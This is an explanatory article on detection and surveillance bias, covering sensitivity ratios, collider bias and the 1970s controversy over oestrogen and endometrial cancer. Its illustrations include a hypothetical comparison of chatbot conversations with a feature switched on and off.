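# Detection bias in incident statistics: telling better detection of harm from harm caused by a feature

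## What is detection bias?

American hospitals that scan more of their surgical patients for blood clots also record more clots. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, counted 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least and 13.5 per 1,000 in the quarter that scanned most. Some of that gap could reflect a real difference in care, but a hospital that scans more patients will find more clots even if clots are no more common among its patients.

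Detection bias is the distortion that arises when people are more likely to find harm in one group than in another. Medical researchers often use "surveillance bias" as a synonym (Hemminki, Hemminki and colleagues, 2017, *Surveillance Bias in Cancer Risk After Unrelated Medical Conditions*). Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Bias in EHR-Based Research on Clinical Exposures and Dementia*, add two more names, informative presence bias and unmasking bias.

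Detection bias can arise whenever someone compares counts of bad outcomes between groups, such as patients on two drugs, cars with and without a driving system, or conversations with a chatbot function on or off. The feature is the property whose effect is in question, such as the drug or the driving system. A harm is the bad outcome itself, whether or not anyone notices it. A recorded incident is a harm that somebody noticed, attributed and entered in the data. Most of the trouble comes from treating a count of recorded incidents as a count of harms.

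The bias can make a harmless feature look dangerous or hide a danger. The entry *Detection bias* in the Catalogue of Bias, an online reference work from Oxford, gives the example of prostate cancer in obese men. Larger men have larger prostates, in which a biopsy needle is more likely to miss a tumour, so doctors overlook more cancers in the group at higher risk. When researchers took prostate size into account, they found a stronger link between obesity and the cancer.

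### From a harm to a recorded incident

A harm reaches a database in several steps and can drop out at any of them. First it has to occur, as when a clot forms in a leg vein. Then somebody has to notice it, and many clots cause no symptoms. The trial protocol *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study in which doctors scanned trauma patients weekly. Nobody had suspected 86% of the clots the scans found, and most of those would presumably have gone unnoticed in a hospital without weekly scans.

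A trigger is whatever causes someone to examine a case, such as a symptom, a complaint, a news story or an automatic flag. A feature can set off a trigger without causing the harm in question. The Catalogue's entry on *Unmasking (detection signal) bias* describes a drug that causes vaginal bleeding. Women who bleed go to the doctor sooner, and the doctor looks for cancer. Doctors therefore diagnose more cancers among the drug's users than among other women, although the drug may have caused only the bleeding.

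Attribution comes next, and it involves two judgements. Someone has to decide what the harm is, and habits differ. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, mentions that British doctors could call an illness "bronchitis" when North American doctors would call it "emphysema". Someone may also have to connect the harm with the feature, and the result depends a lot on how hard they look. Sackett reports two studies of how many young people with thyroid cancer had earlier received radiation. Routine questions and records put the share at 28% of 36 patients in one study and at none of 22 in the other. An intensive search into the same patients' histories raised the figures to 47% and 50%.

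A person then has to report the harm, which shame can discourage. Sackett lists venereal disease and suicide among the conditions that tend to be under-reported. Finally, someone has to record the harm. Doctors don't record every measurement they take, and Wang and colleagues point out that a medical records database gains an entry only when a patient has contact with the health system.

These losses multiply. Suppose staff notice half of all clots, identify four fifths of those correctly, report three quarters of what they identify, and enter every report. Out of 100 clots, 30 are recorded. If a feature then leads staff to notice every clot and changes nothing else, 60 are recorded, twice as many as before, even though patients have the same number of clots.

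### Sensitivity, specificity and the two ratios

Sensitivity is the share of true harms in a group that end up recorded. In the example, it is 30% without the feature and 60% with it. The sensitivity ratio is the second figure divided by the first, which here is 2.

Specificity is the share of harmless cases that staff correctly leave unrecorded. If 1,000 patients have no clot and staff wrongly record one for 20 of them, specificity is 98%. At that specificity, if only 10 in every 1,000 patients have a clot, false entries will outnumber true ones by about two to one, even when staff find every real case. A feature can change specificity as well as sensitivity. Sackett uses the term mimicry bias for cases where an exposure causes a benign disorder that resembles the disease. Wang and colleagues give a possible example, in which a urinary infection can cause temporary confusion that doctors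 mistake for dementia.

Two further numbers compare groups. The risk ratio is the share of people harmed among those with the feature, divided by the share harmed among those without it. In Sackett's figures from the Framingham heart study, 85 of the 547 men in the top quarter for cholesterol developed coronary disease (15.5%), against 116 of the 1,627 other men (7.1%), a risk ratio of about 2.2. The odds of harm are the number of people harmed divided by the number unharmed, and the odds ratio divides the first group's odds by the second's. Here it is 85/462 divided by 116/1,511, or about 2.4. The two ratios are nearly equal when the harm is rare.

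The risk ratio is easier to grasp than the odds ratio, but whether investigators can calculate it directly depends on how they collect data. In a cohort study, such as Framingham, they follow people with and without the feature and count how many in each group come to harm. In a case-control study, they start with people who have already come to harm (the cases), choose others who have not (the controls), and ask how many in each group had the feature. Because the investigators decide how many cases and controls to include, the share of harmed people in the study does not measure how common the harm is, so they cannot calculate a risk ratio directly. They can still calculate an odds ratio, and much of the medical argument about detection bias concerns odds ratios.

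### Causal effect and other explanations

Saying that a feature causes harm means that adding or removing it, with all else unchanged, would change the amount of harm. In the bleeding example, withdrawing the drug would probably lower the number of recorded cancers, because fewer women would bleed and doctors would look for cancer less often. So the drug causes more cancers to be recorded, but the number of records cannot show whether it causes cancer.

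In confounding, unlike in detection bias, the harm really is more frequent in one group, because the feature and the harm share a cause. Sackett gives the example of exercise after a heart attack. In one study, 7 of the 66 survivors who joined an exercise programme had a second attack, against 18 of the 64 who did not join, an odds ratio of 0.30. Investigators then randomly assigned survivors to endurance training or light recreation, and the apparent protection disappeared. In the training group 28 of 387 had another attack, against 21 of 366 in the recreation group, an odds ratio of 1.28. Sackett interprets this to mean that people who join such programmes are healthier to begin with. If so, the non-joiners in the first study did have more heart attacks, and searching both groups equally would not have removed the difference, as it would if detection bias had caused it.

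Real data often reflect both better detection and a real increase in harm. Hemminki and colleagues followed 211,718 Swedish patients with urinary stones and found that, after kidney stones, patients had 54% more cancers than expected from rates in the general population, including cancers of the breast and lung. Doctors use computed tomography to diagnose stones, and these scans can reveal unsuspected tumours. But obesity and diabetes raise the risk of stones and are also known risk factors for cancer, and the investigators conceded that they had not ruled out such explanations.

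Chance also produces gaps, but these tend to shrink as data accumulate, while a bias remains. The Swedish figure of 54% has a very narrow 95% confidence interval, from 50% to 58%, but the interval doesn't measure how much of the excess came from extra scanning. Vineis (2002), in *History of bias*, illustrates the distinction with the metre. The platinum bar that served as the standard was not the length its makers had intended, so comparing rods with it would repeat the same error each time, however precise the comparison.

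In reverse causation, the harm comes first and leads to the feature. For example, a man with an undiagnosed stomach tumour takes antacids for the pain, and a database later lists the antacids before the cancer. Doctors call this protopathic bias when early signs of the harm lead to the feature. It is easy to confuse with detection bias because both can make recorded harms cluster soon after the feature appears. In protopathic bias, the link between the antacids and the tumour is real, but the tumour prompted the antacids rather than the reverse. In pure detection bias, the feature and the tumour may be connected only through the examination that found the tumour.

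Overdiagnosis means finding cases that would never have caused trouble. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, explain that better imaging reveals many anomalies that pose no substantial danger, and that doctors overdiagnose when they label these as disease. Detection bias is instead a flaw in a comparison, and either problem can occur without the other. If doctors screened two groups with equal care, they might find many harmless tumours in both, and the comparison could still be fair. Conversely, the people with undiagnosed dementia whom Wang and colleagues discuss would meet the clinical criteria if anyone assessed them, but they are missing from the data because they are otherwise healthy and seldom see a doctor.

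Sometimes nobody knows whether the extra cases matter. The review *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* notes that routine ultrasound finds more clots in the deep veins without a matching fall in the number that reach the lungs, which suggests that many of the extra clots were harmless. But it also cites an analysis of more than 200,000 patients in which a deep-vein clot was the strongest independent predictor of a clot in the lungs. The extra clots may instead have been dangerous, and doctors could do little about them because they were wary of thinning the blood of someone with a brain injury.

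### Selection bias or information bias?

Epidemiologists commonly divide biases into selection bias, which concerns who gets into a study, and information bias, which concerns what investigators record about the participants. Detection bias can look like either, depending on the study design. In a case-control study that draws its cases from a hospital, a person with an unnoticed tumour never becomes a case, which looks like selection bias. In a cohort study, the same person is already included but is wrongly counted as healthy, which looks like information bias.

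Sackett classified unmasking bias as a sampling bias, but he put diagnostic suspicion bias, where a doctor who knows of an exposure searches harder, under measurement in the body of his paper and under sampling in the appendix. Hemminki and colleagues call surveillance bias a type of information bias. Vineis puts detection bias in the same category, although the study he uses to illustrate it removed the bias by changing the sample. In that 1986 study, Silber and Horwitz examined whether benign breast disease leads to breast cancer. Women with the benign disease get more mammograms, and the crude odds ratio was 2.6. When the investigators sampled patients by the diagnostic procedure they had undergone, the odds ratio fell to 0.9 among mammography patients and 0.8 among biopsy patients.

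Under either label, someone checking a result has to find out what triggered the examination of each case and whether the feature made that trigger more likely.

### History of the concept

People worried about unfair comparisons long before the term "detection bias" existed. Vineis begins with William Augustus Guy, an English professor of forensic medicine who in 1843 compared compositors, who set type sitting or standing still, with pressmen, who did the heavy work of printing. Consumption made up a larger share of illness among the compositors. This could have been because they got less exercise or because weak men chose the lighter trade. Guy interviewed 503 workers, found that only 11 had chosen their trade based on strength or health, and dropped the second explanation.

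Joseph Berkson came closer than Guy to the question of who comes to notice. In 1946 he argued that a person with two diseases is more likely to be hospitalized than a person with one, so two unrelated diseases can appear linked in a study of hospital patients alone. This remained theoretical until 1978, when Roberts, Sackett and colleagues tested it on household interviews. The odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement was 1.06 in the general population, which is almost no link, but 4.06 among people who had been in hospital in the previous six months. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio was lower in the hospital group, at 0.37 compared with 1.89 in the general population. These examples showed Berkson's effect in real patients, but the hospital groups were small (five people had both conditions in the first comparison,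 and one in the second), so the exact odds ratios are unreliable.

By then the matter had become pressing, because case-control studies were quick and cheap and computers had begun to search hospital files for them. A 1978 survey by Fletcher and Fletcher, which Sackett cites, sampled articles from three leading medical journals and found that the share reporting case-control studies had risen from 2% in 1956 to 8% in 1976. Edmond Murphy published a list of biases in 1976. In 1979, a single issue of the *Journal of Chronic Diseases* carried both Alvan Feinstein's methodological appraisal of detection bias and Sackett's catalogue, which had 35 biases of sampling and measurement alone. Oxford's Centre for Evidence Based Medicine, which Sackett founded, counts 56 biases in his full list and estimates that later authors have brought the total to about 150.

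Sackett also proposed to remedy unmasking bias by admitting as cases and controls only people who had undergone identical examinations. He left open whether this would lead to over-matching, where cases and controls are so alike that a real effect may disappear along with the false one. His example was the then unresolved controversy over oestrogen after the menopause and cancer of the lining of the womb.

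## How can unequal searching create an association that is not there?

Sackett's remedy for unmasking bias was to compare only people who had had the same examinations. Simple arithmetic shows when this works and why it can also make a harmless feature look protective.

Take a group of patients, cars or conversations, and call the share that comes to harm the true risk. The recorded risk is the share that someone has entered in the data as harmed. Some of those entries are real harms that somebody found, and others are harmless cases that somebody entered by mistake, so

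recorded risk = sensitivity × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk).

Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, apply this formula to insurance databases, where an algorithm flags patients who appear from their diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures to have had, say, a heart attack. Suppose the true risk is 5%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. Then 4.5% of patients are flagged correctly and 4.75% are flagged by mistake, so the recorded risk is 9.25% and slightly more than half of the recorded cases are wrong.

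If specificity is perfect, the mistakes disappear and only sensitivity × true risk remains. Dividing the recorded risk in the group with the feature by the recorded risk in the other group gives

recorded ratio = true ratio × sensitivity ratio.

A feature that leaves the harm unchanged has a true ratio of 1, so its recorded ratio equals the sensitivity ratio. This is why recorded clots doubled in the earlier example when staff began to notice all of them. Sharvit and Mandel (2026) derive the same result for people with and without a recorded history of disease in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*. The formula also shows that poor detection does not distort the ratio if it is equally poor in both groups, so a register that misses nine in ten harms in each group can still give the true ratio.

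### How large can the bias be?

The share of harms found in any group cannot exceed 1, so if people find a share s of the harms in the less-searched group, the sensitivity ratio is at most 1/s. With s = 0.8, detection bias can multiply the ratio of harms by at most 1.25, so a recorded ratio of 2 would mean a true ratio of at least 1.6. With s = 0.1, the multiplier can reach 10, so the true ratio behind a recorded ratio of 2 could be as low as 0.2.

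A recorded ratio of 3 can come entirely from better detection only if people miss at least two thirds of the harms in the less-searched group. Someone who knows the field can often judge whether that is plausible, even if nobody has measured sensitivity.

The amount of bias that unequal searching can create depends a lot on the harm. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, imagine a trial in which some survivors of a major stroke start taking a blood thinner and others do not. A second major stroke is hard to miss in either group, so s is close to 1 and there can be little bias. But doctors watch the treated patients more closely, so they will hear about more of their headaches. Núñez and Matthews consider death from any cause the only outcome completely exempt from this bias.

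The 1/s limit assumes perfect specificity. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a more general version that allows for false positives (harmless cases recorded as harms). It uses the sensitivity ratio and the false-positive ratio (the false-positive rate with the feature divided by the rate without it). If the feature does not reduce harm, the true ratio must be at least the recorded ratio divided by the larger of these two ratios. Detection can therefore fully explain a recorded ratio of 3 only if at least one of them is 3 or more.

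VanderWeele and Li point out that confounding has to be stronger than a difference in detection to create the same false association. To explain away a recorded ratio of 1.1, a confounder would need a ratio of at least 1.43 with both the feature and the harm, whereas a difference in detection needs a ratio of only 1.1. They still think researchers may be right to worry more often about confounding, because it can affect almost any observational study, while some outcomes, such as death, can be measured with little error.

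### Ten thousand conversations with a feature, ten thousand without

Suppose a company switches on a chatbot function in 10,000 conversations and leaves it off in another 10,000. The function has no effect on harm, and 100 conversations in each group are harmful. Reviewers read every conversation that looks odd and a random 2% of the rest. The function makes 20% of conversations look odd, and 5% look odd without it. The reviewers never mistake a harmless conversation for a harmful one.

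In case A, the oddity is unrelated to harm. With the function on, reviewers read all 2,000 odd conversations and 160 of the other 8,000, or 2,160 in all. One per cent of these are harmful, so reviewers find 21.6 harms on average. With the function off, they read all 500 odd conversations and 190 of the other 9,500, or 690 in all, and find 6.9 harms on average. The recorded ratio is 3.1, although the true ratio is 1. In the formula, sensitivity is 21.6% with the function on and 6.9% with it off.

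The company can easily correct for this by dividing the number of harms found by the number of conversations read. The rate is then 1% in both groups, and the false association disappears. This is a form of Sackett's remedy because it compares only conversations that someone has examined.

The only change in Case B is that harm itself also produces the oddity in half of the harmful conversations, independently of the function. With the function on, a harmful conversation looks normal only if neither cause acts, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So 60 of the 100 harmful conversations look odd, and the random sample catches, on average, 0.8 conversations from the other 40. With the function off, 52.5 look odd and the sample adds about 1.

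| | Case A, function on | Case A, function off | Case B, function on | Case B, function off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conversations read | 2,160 | 690 | 2,199 | 737 |
| Harms found | 21.6 | 6.9 | 60.8 | 53.5 |
| Harms per conversation read | 1% | 1% | 2.8% | 7.3% |

The raw counts in case B are almost right, with a recorded ratio of 1.14, because most harmful conversations that reach a reviewer would do so without the function, which adds only a few. But the correction that worked perfectly in case A now makes harm look less than half as common per conversation read with the function on as with it off. An analyst who trusted this figure would wrongly conclude that the function protects people.

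This happens because the function adds harmless conversations to the pile of odd ones without preventing any harm. With the function on, the pile contains 60 harmful conversations and 1,980 harmless ones, most of which look odd only because of the function. With it off, the pile contains 52.5 harmful conversations and 495 harmless ones.

### What causal diagrams add

Epidemiologists draw such situations as causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. Case A looks like this:

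feature → oddity → reading → recorded incident ← harm

No arrow runs from the feature to harm, but a path of arrows still leads from the feature to the recorded incident, so the feature raises the number of records without affecting harm. Núñez and Matthews draw detection bias this way, with a path from the treatment to the recorded outcome through whatever determines detection. In one of their examples, an observational study found more diagnoses of diabetes among people who started taking statins, which lower cholesterol, than among people who did not. Patients on statins may see a doctor more often, because the doctor is monitoring the drug or because the patients blame it for new symptoms. Each visit is another chance to test for diabetes, which often causes no symptoms, and Núñez and Matthews think this could explain part of the increase.

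Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, call this differential error because the true value of the feature affects the error in measuring the harm. They also warn that a diagram can show the structure of a bias but not its size. The diagram for case A would be the same if the function raised the share of odd conversations from 5% to 6%, but the false ratio would be only about 1.14.

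Case B has the same arrows and one more, from harm to oddity. Two arrows now meet at the oddity:

feature → oddity ← harm

A collider is a variable where two arrowheads meet on a path. Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999), in *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, explain that a path through a collider creates no association between the variables at its ends, as long as nobody selects cases by the collider. Two unrelated causes remain unrelated even if they contribute to the same event. Harm is therefore equally common with and without the function in the full set of 20,000 conversations.

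Selecting which people to study can create an association between unrelated things. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, use the example of a gene variant and smoking, which are unrelated in the population but both cause heart disease. If investigators study only people with heart disease, a patient who lacks the variant must have developed the disease from another cause, so smoking becomes a more likely explanation. Among these patients, smoking is therefore more common in those without the variant, although the variant has no effect on whether anyone smokes. The same happens if investigators select people who take a drug prescribed for heart disease, because they take it as a result of having the disease.

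Reviewers likewise read conversations because they look odd. Among the conversations they have read, one without the function must have looked odd for some other reason, and harm is a likely one. This is selection on a common effect of the function and the harm. Hernán and colleagues propose reserving the term "selection bias" for biases with this structure, including Berkson's bias.

This helps answer the earlier question of whether detection bias is a selection bias or an information bias. In case A, the bias comes from how the company records harm, and comparing only the conversations that reviewers have read removes it. In case B, the same comparison introduces a selection bias that was not in the raw counts. Whether the analyst should make the comparison depends on whether harm causes oddity, which the totals don't show.

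Reviewers cannot tell from the totals whether the figure per conversation read is correct. Suppose that oddity is unrelated to harm, as in case A, but that the function protects people, with about 276 harmful conversations in 10,000 when it is on and 726 when it is off. If 20.4% of conversations with the function and 5.5% of those without it look odd, reviewers will read the same number of conversations and find the same number of harms as in case B. The figure per conversation read is correct here but badly wrong in case B. Robins (2001), in *Data, design and background knowledge in etiologic inference*, makes the general point with a single invented dataset that could have come from any of three study designs, each of which calls for a different analysis. He also applies it to the dispute over oestrogen and womb cancer, which has the form of case B if both the drug and the cancer can cause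 bleeding.

The company could distinguish case B from a function that really is protective if it had recorded why reviewers read each conversation. In case B, reviewers should find about one harm in each group in the random sample of ordinary-looking conversations. If the function were protective, they should find about four harms in that sample with the function on and 14 with it off. The records would also let the company weight each harm found by the inverse of its conversation's chance of being read, which recovers the true ratio of 1 on average.

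According to *Selection bias* (2017), an annotated reading list, epidemiologists knew about selection on a common effect in theory but assumed it was fairly weak. Then a paper proposed that it explained an association with the wrong sign that had baffled researchers on pregnancy and birth for decades. In case B, it is strong enough to turn no effect into an apparent reduction of more than 60%.

Comparing only examined cases is safer when the examination came too early for the harm to have prompted it. In *Postmenopausal hormone use screening and breast cancer*, women taking hormones had more mammograms than other women. Among women with no mammogram in the previous two years, current hormone users were 19.5 percentage points more likely than others to have one in the next two. Among women already screened, the gap was only 4.9 points. The investigators therefore compared only the women already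 screened, and breast cancer rates were still 1.28 times as high among hormone users. They judged that extra screening alone could not plausibly explain the associations. A tumour that appeared later could hardly have caused the earlier mammogram, so the effect of harm on examination, which spoils the correction in case B, is probably weak or missing here.

### How unequal searching hides real harm

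The sensitivity ratio can also be below 1. Suppose that the function in case A doubles harm, so that 200 conversations in 10,000 are harmful with it and 100 without it. Suppose also that it smooths the chatbot's wording, so that only 5% of conversations look odd with the function on, against 20% with it off. Reviewers then find 6.9% of the 200 harms (13.8) with the function on and 21.6% of the 100 harms (21.6) with it off. The recorded ratio is 0.64, so the function appears to prevent about a third of the harm when it actually doubles it.

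Adjusting for the number of conversations read can also hide a real effect. In case B, with the original rates of oddity, suppose the function again doubles the number of harmful conversations to 200. Reviewers now find 121.6 harms with it on and 53.5 with it off, a ratio of 2.3, which is close to the true ratio of 2. But harm per conversation read is 5.4% with the function and 7.3% without it. Reviewers read three times as many conversations in the first group, and an analyst who adjusted for this would wrongly conclude that the function is safe.

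Hernán and Cole make the same point about measurement error in general, which can push an association away from the true one in either direction and can reverse its sign. So evidence that people searched harder in one group is not enough to show that the true effect is smaller than the recorded one.

### What false positives change

So far we have assumed that reviewers never record harm that did not occur. If they do so at the same rate in both groups, the recorded ratio moves towards 1. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* contains an example with true risks of 10% and 5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The recorded risks are 13.5% and 9.25%, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.46. Ii and colleagues show that the ratio shrinks more when the harm is rare. With true risks of 1% and 0.5% and the same sensitivity and specificity,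 the recorded ratio is only 1.08, because most of the recorded harms in both groups are mistakes.

False positives that are more common in one group can raise the recorded ratio above the 1/s limit. Suppose two groups of 10,000 each have 100 harms, and staff find all of them in the first group and 80% in the second. With perfect specificity, the recorded ratio could not exceed 1.25. But suppose staff also wrongly record 2% of harmless cases in the first group and 0.5% in the second. The first group then has 100 true entries and 198 false ones, and the second has 80 true entries and 49.5 false ones, so the recorded ratio is 2.3. VanderWeele and Li's theorem covers this case by dividing the recorded ratio by the ratio of false-positive rates, which is 4. This gives a lower limit of about 0.58 for the true ratio, so the two groups could still have equal rates of harm.

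Extra searching can produce this imbalance even if reviewers are equally careful with every case, because they can only misjudge conversations they read. Suppose they wrongly flag 3% of the harmless conversations they read. In case A, the recorded ratio stays at 3.1, since true and false finds both grow in proportion to the number read. In case B, the extra reading finds few additional true harms, but false flags add 64 finds with the function on and 20 with it off, raising the recorded ratio from 1.14 to 1.69.

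### When the feature is itself a record

In some studies the feature itself had to be detected first, as with the family history of prostate cancer that Sharvit and Mandel discuss. The American Cancer Society recommends that men at average risk discuss screening at 50, and that men whose father or brother was diagnosed before 65 do so at 45. A known family history therefore leads to more screening. But the relative's diagnosis may also have depended on screening, because many men with prostate cancer have no symptoms. Each detected case leads to more searching and so to more detected cases, and a family can acquire a record of disease partly because doctors looked for it.

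Extra searching among people with a recorded history then pushes the ratio up, as in case A, while missed cases push it down by leaving people with an unrecorded history in the comparison group. In the simplest version of Sharvit and Mandel's model, the history is whether an event occurred in the previous period. Suppose an event raises the risk of another in the next period from 10% to 20%, and doctors detect half of all events, whatever the record contains. In the long run, one in 17 people with no recorded recent event has had one. Their higher risk raises the comparison group's average from 10% to 10.6%, so the true ratio of 2 appears as 1.89. Equal sensitivity therefore doesn't fully protect the ratio here, although it does when everyone knows who has the feature.

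If doctors instead detect 53% of events among people with a recorded history and 50% among the others, the two errors almost exactly cancel and the recorded ratio is 2 again. Sharvit and Mandel prove that there is always one point where the errors cancel, provided that some events go undetected in the comparison group and history really does raise the risk. The data exaggerate the effect of history above that point and understate it below.

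The same loop can also reduce detection. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many people thought a second infection unlikely in the short term, so someone with a recorded infection may have seen less reason to test again. Sharvit and Mandel also cite work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on predictive policing. If a police force sends officers to districts where they have previously discovered crime, they will discover more crime there, and the records will seem to justify sending them back. Registries often record diagnoses but not who tested negative or was never tested, so Sharvit and Mandel do not claim to recover the true ratio from such data alone. Their method requires the analyst to supply plausible detection rates from elsewhere, then calculates the true ratio each set of rates would imply.

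## Was the link between oestrogen and womb cancer due to extra examinations?

In the 1960s, American doctors prescribed more and more oestrogen for menopausal symptoms. According to Lucas, in *The Epidemiology of Endometrial Cancer*, sales of oral oestrogen tripled between 1960 and 1970 and peaked at an estimated 17 million prescriptions a year. Endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb, also became more common in North American records between 1960 and 1975.

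Case-control studies soon linked oestrogen to womb cancer. Ziel and Finkle (1975), in *Increased risk of endometrial carcinoma among users of conjugated estrogens*, found that 57% of 94 patients with the cancer had taken oestrogen, compared with 15% of controls of the same age. The risk ratio was 7.6 overall and 13.9 after seven or more years of use. Mack, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Estrogens and endometrial cancer in a retirement community*, drew their controls from a list of all the women in one affluent Californian community and checked oestrogen use in medical and pharmacy records as well as in interviews. They found a risk ratio of 8.0. McDonald and colleagues (1977), in *Exogenous estrogen and endometrial carcinoma*, studied a Minnesota county and found a ratio of 4.9 after six months or more on conjugated oestrogens, a common form of the drug, and 7.9 after three years or more.

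Some doctors were unconvinced. In *The estrogen--cancer controversy*, Greenblatt and Stoddard (1978) argued that the controversy was no reason to deny women the treatment, and noted that the cancer had also become more common in Norway and Czechoslovakia. But even if something else caused the rise in those countries, that would not explain why the women with cancer in a single retirement community had taken much more oestrogen than their neighbours.

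### How bleeding could reveal hidden cancers

Later in 1978, Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein raised a more specific objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Oestrogen can make the lining of the womb bleed. Bleeding after the menopause is a warning sign of cancer, so doctors often investigate it by dilatation and curettage (D&C), widening the neck of the womb and scraping out some of the lining for a pathologist to examine. If many women have small endometrial cancers without symptoms, oestrogen could lead doctors to find cancers it did not cause. Horwitz and Feinstein proposed that the strong association might be, in Robins's words, "wholly attributable to diagnostic bias".

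They tested the idea by sampling patients in two ways. Conventional sampling gave an odds ratio of 11.98, in line with the high figures from earlier studies. They then restricted both groups to women who had undergone a diagnostic procedure of the uterus, using those found to have cancer as cases and those without it as controls. The odds ratio fell to about 1.7.

This was essentially Sackett's remedy for unmasking bias, and it seemed to remove most of the association. But by the 1/s limit, extra detection could raise a true ratio of 1.7 to 11.98 only if at least 86% of the cancers in women who did not take oestrogen went unrecorded.

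### Why the correction could itself be biased

George Hutchison and Kenneth Rothman replied in an editorial in the same issue. Controls are supposed to show how common oestrogen use is among the women from whom the cases came. But if oestrogen causes bleeding, and bleeding leads to a D&C, then oestrogen use will be unusually common among women who have had a D&C. Using these women as controls makes oestrogen look less dangerous than it is.

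A made-up example based on Ziel and Finkle's percentages shows how large this error can be. Suppose 57 of 100 women with cancer and 150 of 1,000 women without it take oestrogen. Among the women without cancer, harmless bleeding leads to a D&C in 10% of oestrogen users and 2% of non-users. The D&C controls would then be 15 women who take oestrogen and 17 who do not.

| | Take oestrogen | Do not | Odds ratio when compared with the cancer patients |
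|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 57 | 43 | |
| Community controls | 150 | 850 | 7.5 |
| D&C controls | 15 | 17 | 1.5 |

The figures in the table fit two explanations. If endometrial cancers almost always come to notice because the tumours themselves bleed, the community controls are the right comparison. Oestrogen then multiplies the odds of cancer by 7.5, and using the D&C controls misses most of the effect. If the cancers are silent and doctors find them only through the same harmless bleeding, doctors are five times as likely to find a cancer in a woman who takes oestrogen. Oestrogen then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and using the community controls overstates that figure fivefold.

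Greenland and Neutra (1981) analysed the bias and its remedies together in *An analysis of detection bias and proposed corrections*. Two decades later, Robins showed that whether analysts should group women by bleeding history when comparing them depends on what they assume about the biology.

Both sampling methods could also be biased, with conventional sampling pushing the ratio up and D&C sampling pushing it down. Horwitz and Feinstein's results would then only place the true ratio between 1.7 and 11.98. To narrow that range, researchers needed to know why women with and without cancer had been examined.

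### One set of cases, three sets of controls

*"Alternative" controls in a case-control study of endometrial cancer and exogenous estrogen* (Hulka, Grimson and colleagues, 1980) compared 256 endometrial cancer patients with three control groups: 316 women admitted to the North Carolina Memorial Hospital for a D&C between 1970 and 1976, 224 gynaecology patients, and 321 women from the community.

Among white women, Hulka and colleagues found a higher risk for long-term and recent oestrogen users when they used the gynaecology or community controls. With the D&C controls, the relative risk did not differ significantly from 1, however long or recently women had taken the drug. The study thus reproduced the disagreement between the two methods with a single set of cancer patients.

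Hulka and colleagues also recorded why women had come to the hospital. Bleeding was a reason for 92% of the cancer patients, 82% of the D&C controls and 22% of the gynaecology controls. Among the D&C controls, women who took oestrogen were more likely to have bled. Among the cancer patients, oestrogen use was not significantly linked to bleeding in the statistical analysis. They concluded that the D&C controls showed signs of detection bias and the cancer patients did not.

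This supports Hutchison and Rothman's reply but does not prove it. If oestrogen had been exposing silent cancers, bleeding should have been more common among the cancer patients who took it than among those who did not. But 92% of the cancer patients bled, which left little room for such a difference. The figure also doesn't show how many bled because of the tumour and how many had a harmless source of bleeding as well.

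Another possible problem with the D&C controls was that some had hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb lining that oestrogen can cause and that sometimes precedes cancer. These women would make poor controls if they were already partway to the disease. But when Hulka and colleagues excluded them, the results barely changed. Among the D&C controls, the link between oestrogen and bleeding appeared specifically in women without hyperplasia, so it did not depend on those who had it.

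### Were there enough hidden cancers?

Horwitz and Feinstein's explanation could be right only if many womb cancers went undiagnosed. With two colleagues, they looked for these cancers in examinations of the dead, which can reveal tumours that doctors missed in life (Horwitz, Feinstein and colleagues, 1981, *Necropsy diagnosis of endometrial cancer and detection-bias in case/control studies*). Such tumours show that detection in life is incomplete, but they can explain the association only if there are enough of them.

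Modern hysterectomies give a rough idea of how common undetected womb cancer is. The meta-analysis *Incidence, Prognosis, and Management of Occult Endometrial Carcinoma After Hysterectomy* pooled studies of women who had the operation for apparently benign conditions. About 0.33% turned out to have endometrial cancer, with a plausible range across settings from below 0.1% to about 0.9%. The rate was several times higher in women aged 55 or over than in younger women.

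Lucas cites an estimate that, from the age of 50, 3.6% of oestrogen users develop endometrial cancer within ten years, against 0.8% of non-users. The gap of 2.8 percentage points is about eight times the pooled figure for hidden cancers and three times the top of the range, so finding every hidden cancer at once would explain only a fraction of it. The comparison is crude, because new silent tumours would form during the ten years and many of the surgical patients had already had tests that could have caught a cancer. Still, extra examination could explain the whole gap only if silent tumours formed quickly and most of them would otherwise have gone undetected.

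Pathologists might also have been mistaking hyperplasia for cancer, which would be a failure of specificity rather than extra sensitivity. Horwitz's side of the dispute largely ruled this out. In *Histopathologic distinctions in the relationship of estrogens and endometrial cancer*, three additional reviewers examined slides from 233 patients. Disagreements among all the pathologists ranged from 2% to 16%, and the investigators concluded that misdiagnosis was uncommon.

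The slides also showed that cancer patients who had taken oestrogen often had benign overgrowth alongside the tumour, especially when the tumour was grade 1, the least abnormal under the microscope. The investigators suggested that bleeding from the benign tissue had led doctors to find the cancer. But the same combination would appear if oestrogen had caused both the overgrowth and the cancer, so the slides were not evidence for one explanation over the other.

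### Women who took oestrogen because they were bleeding

Some of the association may have come from protopathic bias, with doctors prescribing oestrogen for bleeding that an undiagnosed tumour had caused.

*The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies* reports that about 10% of the patients who had taken oestrogen specifically said their doctor had prescribed it for bleeding. It also cites another study, in which 7 of 23 users had received oestrogen for bleeding before their cancer was diagnosed.

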